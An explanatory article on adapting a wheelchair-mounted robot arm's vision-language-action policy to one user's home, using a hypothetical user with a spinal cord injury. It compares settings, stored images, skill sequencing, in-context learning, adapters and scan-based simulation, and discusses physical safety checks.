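# Adapting a robot arm's manipulation policy to one user's home after deployment

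## What a robot arm has to learn after it arrives in a home

An assistive robot arm is a motorized arm, usually mounted on the side of a power wheelchair, that reaches, grasps and carries for a person whose own arms cannot. With commercial versions, the user moves the gripper in one direction at a time with a joystick, presses a switch to turn the wrist instead, and presses it again to close the fingers. Lifting one cup takes many such steps. In newer research systems, the user can name the task, and a learned program produces the movements.

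The arm's manipulation policy, the program that controls its movements, is trained on other people's kitchens, bodies and habits. Someone then has to adapt it to the one person who will live with it. Personalization means any lasting change of this kind, whether or not it alters the program's weights, the numbers that training sets.

### What the program takes in and puts out

Roboticists call the learned program a policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

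π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

Here I stands for the camera images at time t, ℓ for an instruction such as "bring me the cup", and q for the arm's joint positions. Given these inputs, π gives the probability of each possible movement A.

A is usually an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the policy produces all at once. Large policies run only a few times a second, but motors need new commands tens of times a second, so each chunk supplies the commands between runs. Chunks also limit how much small errors build up from step to step. However, they make the arm act on a slightly old image. If a chunk holds 25 movements and the robot carries out 50 a second, the last movement is based on an image half a second old, and a person can turn their head in that time.

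*π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot whose policy sends target poses for the arms and gripper 50 times a second. Simple motor controllers move the joints toward those targets, and no other software plans a path or checks for collisions. That may be enough for putting dishes in a sink, but when the arm carries a cup to someone's mouth, something outside the policy has to check for collisions.

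Most of these policies learn by imitation. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and the commands, and training adjusts the weights until the recorded movement becomes the likely one. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the standard form, behavior cloning, in which training minimizes

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, ℓ) ]

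where θ is the weights, a is the operator's recorded movement, o≤ₜ is everything the sensors have registered up to time t, and E averages over all the demonstrations. The loss shrinks as the policy gives more probability to what the operator did. It has no term for spilled water or for a straw that pokes a lip. Whatever care the operator took gets in only so far as it shows in the recorded movements. The recordings also lean toward success: the last training stage of π0.5 kept only successful attempts below a length limit, which probably leaves few examples of getting out of trouble.

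A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy built on a model already trained on images and text from the web. From the web data, the model learns to link the word "straw" to what a straw looks like, and from robot demonstrations it then learns the movements. The term comes from Google's RT-2 system in 2023. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion weights, but some newer ones have fewer than a billion and run on consumer graphics cards.

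Most VLAs also have no memory. The typical one uses only the current time step, according to Kadam and Parsa. A user who explains on Monday that the straw should stop further to the left will have to explain it again on Tuesday unless some part of the system stores the change.

### Why a good policy fails in a new home

A policy works best on inputs that resemble its training data. When the camera, room, objects or person differ from those in training, success tends to drop, and the size of the drop depends a lot on what differs. Roboticists call this mismatch distribution shift.

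*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested in simulation how changed conditions affect manipulation policies. It varied seven aspects of LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, including the lighting, the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 97.1% on the unchanged tasks, 88.7% under new lighting, 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% from a new starting pose.

Those scores are now out of date, but part of the pattern has lasted. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy, ABot-M0, scores 80.0% across all 10,030 variants, with 94.9% under new lighting, 65.7% under camera changes and 60.8% under new starting poses. These figures don't cleanly rank the policy's weaknesses, because the kinds of change differ in difficulty. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% overall and 96.2% on new starting poses, but only 60.9% when the camera moves, which is 14.9 points below the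 best competing policy on that test. In simulation, new geometry is still a large problem, though new colors and lighting have become a fairly small one.

The same thing happens on a real arm. *Reflective VLA* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations from ten camera positions, then tested them on five of those and five new ones, with 25 trials at each. An ordinary policy put an object into a box 88% of the time from familiar positions and 32% from unfamiliar ones. For a small bowl, the rates were 68% and 16%. A version that also took in its own recent movements and their visible results succeeded 76% and 64% of the time on the same two tasks from unfamiliar positions, so a better design can recover much of the loss. This matters for a wheelchair arm because its camera is mounted wherever the chair has room for a bracket, and moves when the bracket hits a door frame.

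In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark on a low-cost physical robot, however, pretrained VLAs did about as well with new object colors and shapes as with familiar ones. They failed at counting. After training on shaking the pepper once and three times, none could reliably shake it twice. More varied training data also helped in *π0.5*, where performance in unseen mock homes generally rose as the number of places in the household data increased from 3 to 104. The 104-place model did about as well as one whose training included the test homes.

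That last result covers only tidying tasks on the kinds of robot that supplied the training data, so it doesn't show that a large enough collection of kitchens makes adapting to any single kitchen unnecessary in general. In *Splat2Act*, Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026) found that the same policy, run without adaptation on a different robot, picked up nothing in two scanned rooms. None of these tests required moving the arm to a person's mouth, so they leave open how much a change in the user's body matters compared with a change of kitchen counter.

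### The people who use these arms, and how they give commands

The users are people with little or no use of their arms. Some have a spinal cord injury in the neck. Others have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a muscular dystrophy, which weaken the muscles progressively, or cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement that stems from early damage to the brain. What they can still control differs from person to person, and so do the devices:

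- A joystick has two or three axes and is proportional, meaning that a harder push moves the arm faster. Some users can manage only one of the axes.
- A sip-and-puff switch is a tube that turns sucking and blowing into commands along a single axis.
- A head array is a set of pads in the headrest. Pressing the head against a pad switches a command on or off, with no degrees in between.
- Muscle sensors on the skin pick up the voltage of a muscle the user can still tense, in the jaw or shoulder for instance, and typically yield one or two on-off commands.
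- Speech can carry a whole request at once.

A gripper moves in three directions and turns about three axes, so a user with a one-axis device has to switch among six modes to control all of its motion. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, did kitchen and eating tasks with a joystick, a sip-and-puff switch and a head array. One of the eight lacked the arm movement needed for the joystick, and another wore a neck brace and could not use the head array. Choosing the input device is therefore part of personalizing the arm, even among users with the same diagnosis.

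Speech avoids mode switching, but it isn't always reliable. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, learned from a long-term partner with a disability that the accuracy of speech devices varies with vocal strength, which changes from day to day. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) describes a system controlled by gaze alone for users who have no usable speech. The system is meant to avoid extra equipment because many of these users already depend on speech computers or ventilators.

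Users also have to correct the robot through these narrow channels. A correction is any signal from a person that the robot should have moved differently, from a push to a spoken phrase. An engineer in a laboratory can take hold of the arm or demonstrate the task again by remote control, but many of the people described here can do neither. One way around this is to leave the policy unchanged, as *Assistron* (2026) does with a VLA. It blends the user's joystick commands into the VLA's movements at the moments where the VLA tends to fail. This requires a user who can work a joystick, and the policy doesn't improve with use.

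There is little evidence from the users themselves. Nanavati and colleagues note that only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots include people with the relevant disabilities, and that the share is even lower for studies that evaluate a finished system.

### An invented case

Dana is a hypothetical user. She is 44, and eleven years ago she injured her spinal cord at C4, the fourth segment of the neck. She can speak, breathe unaided and move her head, but she can't move her arms or hands. She drives her wheelchair with a head array of three pads, one on each side of her head and one behind it. The robot arm is on the right of the chair, with one camera at its wrist and another on a post behind her shoulder. She asks for things by speaking into a microphone on the headrest. Pressing any pad while the arm is moving stops it.

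Dana's kitchen is narrow, with an east-facing window over the sink. An aide comes from 7:00 to 9:30, gets her into the chair, fills a lidded cup, puts in a bendable straw and leaves it on the counter. The arm has to fetch the cup, bring the tip of the straw to within a few centimeters of her lips and hold still while she drinks. Dana is alone from 9:30 until a second aide comes for an hour at 12:30, and again from 13:30 until her brother gets home at 17:30, so for seven hours a day nobody else is there to catch a mistake. An occupational therapist visits once a month.

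The prototype in *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) comes close to this, with a low-cost, speech-controlled arm mounted beside a wheelchair tray. A language model turns a request like "bring the cup up so I can drink" into a structured form that names the object and the destination. A small vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the arm only after fixed rules have checked the form. The VLA was fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specific set of data) on 50 demonstrations for each pair of object and destination. A detector on the device recognizes the word "stop" and signals the arm's controller directly.

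The system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly, completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and halted on all 20 stop commands, typically about a fifth of a second after the word. Most of the failed deliveries were missed grasps, and success varied with lighting and background. The tests used lab members at a fixed tray, and the first author spoke all 60 commands. The system would probably do worse for a user with a tired voice and a radio playing.

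### Kitchen, body and preferences

Three things about Dana's arm need fitting, and each of them changes at several speeds.

| | Hardly ever | Over months or years | From day to day, or within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | counter height, cupboards, the window | a new cup, a moved kettle | where the cup stands, the sunlight, how the chair is parked |
| Body | the level of her injury | strength and range of head movement | posture in the chair, fatigue, pain, voice |
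| Preferences | the side from which the cup should come | the speed she is comfortable with | how close the straw should stop, whether she has company |

The top of the body column would be different for somebody with ALS, because nothing there stays fixed. Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out that the help a person needs can change within a day because of pain or fatigue, and over longer periods because of rehabilitation, illness or aging.

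A user's preferences depend on the setting. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with a man with quadriplegia who used a feeding arm at home for five days. He ate ten meals with it, some while working, some while watching a film and some with his caregiver, and the arrangement of the chair, robot and plate varied. The researchers concluded that users can cope with this variety if they can adjust the system themselves.

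Some adaptation needs no training. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate module that finds the user's own object in the image, marks it, and rewrites the instruction to match. This would help the arm distinguish Dana's cup from her brother's, but not determine how close to her face to stop.

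### The update cycle and its risks

Suppose the straw stops two centimeters to the left of Dana's mouth, and she says "further right". Her correction is the signal for an update, in which the system changes a stored setting or an engineer trains a new version of the policy with her correction in the data. The new version is the candidate, and the one in use is the incumbent. A test away from her face then checks whether the candidate can do both the old tasks and the new one. If it passes, someone releases it to her robot arm and keeps the incumbent as a backup. After release, monitoring can reveal signs in daily use that the change was a mistake, and these become the next signal.

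No established method adapts a robot arm's policy in a home without experts nearby. Kadam and Parsa list learning safely from deployment, across many tasks and with little human supervision, among the field's open questions. The strongest example they cite is RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that improved laundry folding and espresso making but still relies on experts to intervene.

*StageCraft* (2026) observes that vision-language-action models in general can lose older abilities when trained on a narrow set of new examples. A robot arm updated to handle a new cup might therefore get worse at opening the refrigerator door.

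A loss of safe behavior is harder to notice. Suppose the incumbent policy slows down near Dana's face, and she has asked several times for the cup to come sooner. A candidate policy that learns from those requests may still deliver every cup, and so have a perfect success rate, but bring the straw to her at a speed that could hurt her.

The signal may also be wrong from the start. The feeding study lists accidental button presses and voice devices that fail in noisy rooms among the things that go wrong at mealtimes. Xiao and Cossovich add that a microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. Their prototype mishandled 5 of 60 commands under easy conditions; if corrections fared no better, about one in twelve would be mishandled. Even a correction that the system hears perfectly can teach the arm the wrong thing. By mid-afternoon Dana may have slid to the right in her chair,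 so that the straw stops in its usual place but misses her mouth. If the arm responded to her correction with a permanent shift of two centimeters, it would miss on the other side the next morning, when she is sitting straight again.

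## Deciding what may change: settings, memory, choice of skills or network weights

When Dana says "further right", the arm should move the straw's stopping point two centimeters to the right. The system could store this correction as a setting, as a remembered fact about how she sits, or as new weights in the policy. A setting affects one movement, but new weights can affect every task the arm performs. Small changes are easier to test and undo, so it makes sense to try them first, although they can't fix every complaint.

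### Bounded settings

A bounded setting is a number or option that the user can change within limits chosen by an engineer. For example, Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington let users of their feeding arm set how far from the mouth the fork stops, how fast it moves there, and whether the robot waits for a command before each step. Users can also change the positions the arm passes through and try the resulting movement immediately. Whatever they choose, the controller aborts an approach to the face if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple.

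The man who used this arm at home for five days needed the settings more often than its designers had expected. He alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, so he began each meal by checking the stored positions against that day's arrangement of plate, laptop and pillow or headrest. The face detector became unreliable in bad light, and he didn't want the fork moving toward his eyes on its own. He found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, then made that movement himself with one button.

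The fork came in at eye level, and no setting he changed made it come from below. This was probably because the arm always moved to his mouth in a straight line, from a starting position that also had to give the camera a view of his face.

### Asking for a change in ordinary words

A settings menu only helps a user who knows which setting to change. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding arm that takes spoken or typed requests instead. Each of its skills is a behavior tree, a branching plan of steps with adjustable values, such as low, medium or high speed. A large language model turns a request like "Feed me as fast as you can" into changes to those values, and the system rejects any value outside its range. The model can also add steps, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from positions that the team has already tested. The system then displays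 a short summary of the changes.

The team had talked to 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request. By the team's count, FEAST can handle 36 of them, compared with 17 for the Washington arm. Two users, one with a C4–C6 injury close to Dana's, then used FEAST to eat six meals at home over several days. It also successfully brought them a drink with a straw in 15 of 16 attempts. Both users had helped to develop the system, and the researchers stepped in 18 times, so a newcomer using the arm alone would probably do worse.

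One of the two users asked to end each sip by pressing a button. The language model also applied the change to the fork and the face wiper. The safety check allowed this because it was a permitted edit. The summary mentioned all three tools, and the user corrected the problem after several more requests.

The settings also had limits. The same user set a waiting time to 100 seconds, the top of the given range, and found it too short. The user also asked for more ranch dressing on potatoes than on chicken, but one dipping value covered all foods, so the user had to keep changing it between bites.

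### The decision-tree study

A decision tree can hold conditions of that kind. It is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value, and a therapist can read it. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) built such trees from the comments of 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce its actions, and how much distance it should keep.

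Every participant answered in three ways, in varying order. A questionnaire with fixed options took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ran from 4 to 226 words. In the remaining method, participants repeatedly picked the better of two robot behaviors. It required 153 choices, and participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

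Participants rated free comments better than paired choices on every scale of the NASA-TLX, a standard workload survey. Compared with the fixed questionnaire, comments were less mentally and physically demanding, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attributed the higher averages to one participant who had come straight from the paired choices and was exhausted. In a group of 10, one person can shift an average that much. The study gives good reason not to put Dana through 153 comparisons, but it only weakly supports the idea that talking is easier for her than filling in a short questionnaire.

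To build the trees, a language model goes through the task phase by phase and sorts each comment under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing what a person can do and wants to do. It then records a default, any exceptions, and a reason for each. For example, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches from the side, because side approaches made the user uneasy. A further step turns these notes into one tree for each setting. In early trials without the clinical headings, the trees contained severe logical errors, though the researchers ran no formal comparison.

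The system repeats the process ten times, and a language model from a different company scores each set of trees, Π:

S(Π) = Σⱼ Σ_c Judge(πⱼ, c)

Here πⱼ is the tree for setting j, and c runs over three criteria: each question must test exactly one observable condition, each question must have separate yes and no branches, and every path must end in an allowed value. A tree gets 5 points on a criterion if it has no violations and 1 point if it has four or more. With three settings, a perfect set scores 45. The system keeps the highest-scoring of the ten sets, but if none is perfect, it stops and asks for human review. In a test on 360 versions of the trees with planted errors, the judge scored them with 97% accuracy.

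However, the judge is instructed to ignore clinical logic, so a tree that speeds the robot up as it nears someone's face could get full marks if every branch was in order. People have to catch that mistake. Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the trees and found that each had survived intact. Three occupational therapists then rated the trees for physical risk and for fit with the user's comments, and Shankar and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the trees are safe. However, their 90% figure is how often the three therapists' ratings fell within a point of each other. It measures agreement between the therapists, which doesn't establish that their ratings are correct.

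Nobody ran the finished trees on a robot. In the videos a hidden operator controlled the arm, and the task left out handovers and feeding. All the participants could speak or type. Dana's preferences, such as "slow within 30 centimeters of my face, otherwise medium", would fit the format well. It is still unknown whether a rule like that feels comfortable with a straw at the lips.

### Stored facts and reference images

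Some of what the arm has to know isn't a matter of degree, such as which cup is Dana's. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, the system's memory of an object is about five photographs. When the user asks for "my cup", a detector finds every cup in view, and each photograph counts as one vote for the cup it most resembles:

b* = argmaxᵢ Σₖ 1[ i = argmaxⱼ cos(eⱼ, zₖ) ]

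where zₖ is a numerical summary of photograph k, eⱼ is the same kind of summary for cup j in the camera image, and cos measures how similar the two are. The system tints the winning cup, say red, and changes the instruction to "the red cup". Tracking software keeps the tint in place while the arm moves. The policy needs both the tint and the new wording, and if either is missing it picks among similar cups more or less at random.

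The method outperformed an unaided policy in simulation and on a small real arm. It also outperformed an alternative that trains a new internal "word" for the object, because the policy's attention to that word drifted as the arm moved.

However, the voting rule always produces a winner. If Dana's cup is in the dishwasher and her brother's is on the counter, the rule as written tints his. If the detector finds no cup in a camera's image, the policy receives that image unmarked and keeps running. Deleting the photographs undoes the change, but a test with only the right cup on the counter would miss both problems. The test also needs lookalikes and a counter without her cup.

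### New sequences of tested skills

An arm can do new things without learning new movements by combining its existing skills differently. FEAST uses a planner to do this. Each skill has a list of what must be true before it starts and what will be true afterwards. If the user asks for a drink while the arm is holding the fork, the planner uses these lists to plan the steps of putting down the fork, picking up the mug and bringing it to the mouth. For Dana, a planner could add wiping her chin after each drink if the arm already has a wiping skill.

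The weak point is the list of what will be true after a skill runs, because FEAST's planner updates its record as if each skill had worked. In some failed transfers during the home meals, the robot didn't detect the failure and went back to the plate for more food with the previous piece still on its fork. The users got around this by telling it to skewer an empty part of the plate.

Restoring the old sequence is simple, but testing a new one takes more work than it appears to, because a skill that is safe from its usual starting position may not be safe from where another skill leaves the arm. Ten skills make 90 ordered pairs to test, which is probably why Jenamani and colleagues allow extra retreats only from positions they have tried.

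### Learning from recent attempts, and steering

A policy can also adapt by taking in a record of its own recent attempts. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, call this in-context reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and it normally works by changing the weights. In VLRLA the rewards go into a history instead, and the policy becomes

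π_ψ(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ, Cₜ), with Cₜ = {(oᵢ, Aᵢ, rᵢ, dᵢ) : i < t}

This formula adds a history C to the earlier formula for a policy. C holds past inputs, movements and rewards (r), with d marking the end of each attempt. The weights ψ stay fixed during use. The policy can use the history because an added module has been trained on records of gradual improvement. In one kind of record, the robot first works alone, then an operator corrects the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, then all of it.

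On a real arm, an ordinary π0.5 policy put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate in 21 of 45 runs. With the added module, the arm succeeded in 19 of 45 runs on its first attempt and 28 of 45 on its fourth. In 12 simulated tasks, average success rose from 50.9% to 63.4%, compared with 60.0% for a method that retrains the weights. The two methods performed equally well on the six tasks not in VLRLA's training data.

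The module helps only after some attempts, and early failures near Dana's mouth are much worse than a dropped grape. Somebody also has to tell the arm which attempts succeeded. Undoing the change requires switching off the module, because clearing the history only takes the arm back to its first attempt, which on the fruit task was slightly worse than the original policy. Testing is also harder, because the arm may behave differently after Monday's attempts than after Tuesday's, and a test covers only the histories that somebody tried.

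Run-time steering also keeps the main policy fixed, but pushes it toward some of the movements it can already make. Many recent policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so different noise leads to different movements. As examples of steering, Shi and colleagues mention DSRL, which trains a small second policy to choose the noise, and π0.7, which accepts pictures of intermediate goals alongside the instruction. Blending joystick commands into the policy's movements, as Assistron does, also counts as steering.

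Steering might get the arm to favor one side if the policy's training included approaches from both, but it probably can't produce an approach the policy never learned. Turning steering off restores the old behavior, but a steering program that learns, as DSRL's does, has its own weights and needs testing like any other candidate.

### Changing the weights

If the policy lacks a movement the task needs, an engineer usually has to train weights. The engineer can train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed, or use full fine-tuning, which can change all of the original weights. Either method could teach the arm a new grasp, given suitable examples.

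Like full fine-tuning, an adapter can influence every movement the policy makes while it is switched on, including movements that have nothing to do with the new cup. An adapter is easier to undo, because the engineer can just remove it, but both options call for a retest of the old tasks and of safe behavior near the user. Both also take more work up front. Shi and colleagues estimate that collecting the data for an update during use takes tens of minutes to hours and a lot of human effort.

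### Sorting Dana's complaints

Suppose that over one month Dana makes the following complaints about the cup:

- "Slow down near my face." A speed setting fixes this.
- "It pulls away before I've finished." The arm needs a different signal for the end of a sip. A FEAST user had the same trouble, because the robot mistook leaning in to drink for a nod, and a button solved it. Dana can't easily talk with a straw in her mouth, but she could press a head pad while the arm holds still.
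- "That's my brother's cup." Reference photographs should fix this.
- "Come from lower down, I can't see past the cup." If the approach is a fixed straight line, as it was on the Washington arm, this needs a new movement. An engineer could program one or train the policy on examples.
- "It keeps dropping the new tumbler." This probably needs a new grasp, and so new weights, unless the arm has a suitable grasp and is choosing the wrong one.

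It is harder to tell what should change in response to "further right." A sideways offset is enough if the straw always stops two centimeters to the left, but if her posture is the cause, the arm has to get better at finding her mouth. The aide could easily check which it is by noting where the straw stops at several times of day before anyone changes anything.

### Whether fixed weights make the arm safe

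One good reason to leave the weights alone is that training then can't erase skills the arm already has, such as opening the refrigerator. But a change isn't necessarily safe just because it leaves the weights fixed.

Changing the order of skills can cause harm even when each skill has passed its tests. For example, the arm brings the straw to Dana's mouth, waits for her signal and backs away. She complains that the arm blocks her view of the television, so the system moves "back away" ahead of "wait for the signal". Now the arm pulls the straw out while she is drinking. A wrong memory can be worse. If the arm mistakes her brother's cup for hers and the cup holds hot coffee, the coffee will burn her mouth even if the arm delivers it perfectly. Settings can also combine badly. A top speed that is safe at 10 centimeters from the lips may not be safe at 3, but FEAST's check, as described, tests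 whether each value is within its own range.

Most of the protection in these cases has to come from limits outside the policy. The Washington arm's force limit works the same way whether the last change was to a setting or to the weights. FEAST uses a soft silicone straw. It also stops if it detects a face outside the zone where the user's head should be, which guards against mistaking a caregiver's face for the user's. But none of these measures would detect hot coffee, so somebody still has to think through what a particular change could do.

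These studies didn't measure how much retesting each option needs, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on what each change can affect.

| Option | Can express | Cannot express | How to undo it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded settings | speed, distance, pauses, simple conditions | a new path or grasp | restore the old value | the ends of the range, in combination with other settings |
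| Stored facts and images | which cup is hers, where it usually stands | how to grip it | delete the entry | lookalikes, missing objects, facts that have gone out of date |
| Choice and order of skills | a wipe after each drink | a movement that no skill contains | restore the old sequence | each new transition, also after a failed step |
| Learning from context | better aim after a few attempts | a better first attempt without any history | switch off the module | first attempts, and behavior after several different histories |
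| Run-time steering | a preference among known movements | movements the policy never learned | switch off the steering | every task it steers |
| Adapter | a new grasp or path | skills missing from both the old policy and the new examples | remove the adapter | the new task, all old tasks, safe behavior near the user |
| Full fine-tuning | the same, with more room for large changes | skills missing from both the old policy and the new examples | reload a saved copy of the old policy | the new task, all old tasks, safe behavior near the user |

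## Fitting the policy to one kitchen from little data

Teaching Dana's robot arm a new grasp for her tumbler normally takes examples of the arm picking it up from her counter, and nobody in the house can easily produce hundreds of them. Researchers have tried to train with fewer examples by using a scanned copy of the room, a video of a person doing the task, or a few demonstrations by remote control.

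### What the training changes

The engineer fine-tunes a pretrained policy such as π0.5 on the new examples, which changes its weights but not the form of its inputs and outputs. π0.5 and many other recent policies learn by flow matching, which minimizes

L(θ) = E [ ‖ v_θ(xₜ, o, t) − (a − ε) ‖² ], with xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here a is a chunk of movements from a demonstration, ε is random noise of the same size, and o is everything the robot sees and has been told. The number t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture xₜ is movement and how much is noise; it isn't clock time. The network v_θ receives the mixture and must output the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. The loss is the squared error of that output, averaged over many demonstrations, noises and values of t.

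For example, suppose the demonstrated movement is 4 centimeters forward, the noise is −2 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 1, and the correct output is 4 − (−2) = 6. Half of the way remains, so adding half of 6 takes the mixture from 1 to 4. When the robot is in use, it has no demonstration to mix in, so the policy starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions in a few small steps.

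Flow matching starts from noise, which helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half of the demonstrations pass to the left of the kettle and half to the right, a network that outputs one best guess may average them and hit the kettle. With flow matching, some noise samples produce a path to the left and others a path to the right. But with only a few dozen demonstrations, the policy can reach a very low loss by memorizing where everything stood.

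The engineer also has to choose which weights to train. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adapters for language models. To a layer's fixed weight matrix W₀, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the matrix W₀ has 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights. A rank-32 adapter adds the product BA to W₀, where B is 2,048 × 32 and A is 32 × 2,048. Together, B and A have 131,072 weights, about 3% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the policy's old behavior, and subtracting BA afterwards restores W₀.

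*On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie, 2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on a real industrial arm. Both methods trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 200 demonstrations of each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a bolt. The fully fine-tuned policy completed 76% of the steps on average and the policy with rank-32 adapters 74%, a difference too small to detect in 80 attempts each. The adapters reduced memory for the weights and the training state from 36.2 to about 10.8 GiB, and the rank-32 version trained on a consumer graphics card.

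However, that version used adapters for only part of the network. The image encoder, which turns camera pixels into features for the rest of the policy, was trained in full and made up about 415 million of the 496 million trained weights. The score fell to 43% when the encoder was given an adapter instead of being trained in full, and to 14% when it was frozen. Removing the adapters would therefore not fully undo an update, because the image encoder would still be changed. The engineer would also need a saved copy of the old encoder.

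Ye and colleagues froze the same kind of image encoder in Splat2Act and still got a working policy. They used π0.5, trained everything else in full, and chose tasks that need less precision than a bolt does, and any of these could explain the difference. How a model was pretrained also matters. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) tested several policies in simulation with the whole vision-language part frozen. π0.5 dropped from 98% to 47% on long tasks, while recent versions of GR00T, NVIDIA's family of robot policies, changed by at most 6 points. GR00T's developers had also kept that part largely frozen during pretraining.

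The best adapter size also varies. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that moving a policy to an unfamiliar robot takes much larger adapter ranks than language tasks do, but Ferchau and colleagues saw no gain above rank 32. A fine-tuning setup that worked for one policy and arm may not work for another.

### Training data from a phone scan

Splat2Act replaces the human demonstrator with a simulation of the user's own rooms. Its robot is the Stretch 3, a wheeled base with a telescoping arm. The process has five steps:

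1. Somebody walks through the space with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes, recording color and depth. They also photograph each object the robot should handle, once, and note its dimensions.
2. Software reconstructs the space as a cloud of soft colored blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, from which a computer can render realistic images from new viewpoints. It then extracts a solid surface from the cloud, so that simulated objects rest on the counter instead of falling through it. Another program turns each photograph into a 3D model.
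3. A search program locates the floor and looks for upward-facing surfaces of a suitable height and size. For each surface, it looks for places where the robot could stand with at least six possible object positions within 70 centimeters.
4. A scripted controller picks up the objects in simulation. It doesn't need cameras, because the simulator supplies the exact position of everything. If a grasp fails, the controller resets the scene and tries another. The computer saves the successful attempts, together with what the robot's cameras would have shown.
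5. An engineer fine-tunes π0.5 in two stages, first on 1,024 pickups of several hundred publicly available objects, then on about 500 pickups of the user's own objects.

One graphics processor produces about 60 successful demonstrations an hour, so the two stages need roughly 25 hours of simulation. Ye and colleagues estimate that half an hour of remote control would cover only one surface and one set of objects. *Demonstration Synthesis from a Single Scan via Gaussian Splatting* (2026) does something similar with a smaller system for a single tabletop. *One Scan is Enough* (2026) uses an iPhone scan to adapt a policy for driving around a building.

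### Results in the scanned room

Ye and colleagues tested the method on a pill bottle, a can of Spam and a can of tomato soup, in an office and a conference room. Before adaptation, π0.5 scored 0% in both rooms. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar robot and its different movement commands, so the score is little indication of how hard the rooms were. A better baseline is a policy that had practiced on the public objects in all 101 scanned scenes. It succeeded at 37.5% of the office tasks.

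The best office policy did both stages of training in the office and completed 25 of 40 tasks (62.5%). Without the first stage, the success rate was 45.0%. In the conference room, the success rate was 51.4% after a first stage on all 101 scenes, 42.9% with no first stage, and 37.1% after a first stage in the office. The general practice in the first stage seems to help if it includes the right room or many rooms.

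The researchers then ran the best office policy on the real robot, with three attempts at each of 12 tasks. It succeeded in 63.9% of attempts, compared with 66.7% on the same tasks in simulation. The simulated figure comes from only 12 attempts, though, and 8 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 85%. A second policy did better on the real robot than in simulation, at 58.3% against 50.0%. The real arm was less precise, but its flexible gripper and rubber fingertips made up for some of the error. The match is close enough that a reconstructed home is worth trying for testing updates too.

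Clutter made a larger difference, and most kitchen counters have some. In simulation, the best policy picked up 71.4% of objects that stood alone and 52.6% of those with other objects around them.

Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using four objects. On one surface, success rose from 25% with 8 arrangements per object to 75% with 16. On four surfaces, reaching 75% took 24 arrangements on each. Each percentage comes from 8 to 32 attempts and is probably optimistic, because the test arrangements apparently came from the training data. Still, a dozen demonstrations of one grasp in one spot would probably not be enough for a whole kitchen.

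### One video or a few demonstrations

A person can also show the robot the task. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a version of π0.5 that takes a first-person video V of somebody doing the task as an extra input:

π(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ, V)

The system samples eight frames from the video and keeps the most informative parts of each. It also compares the video with the robot's current view to extract what matters at the present stage of the task. The policy uses both when it generates movements. The new task requires no robot demonstrations or further training.

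However, the preparation takes a lot of data and manual work. The researchers trained the system on 13 simulated tasks with 550 robot demonstrations each, 65 human videos, and handwritten descriptions of every phase of every task. It then succeeded in 29.5% of attempts on 26 new simulated tasks, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary π0.5 with the same robot data. With one description per task instead of one per phase, its success rate fell to 12.7%.

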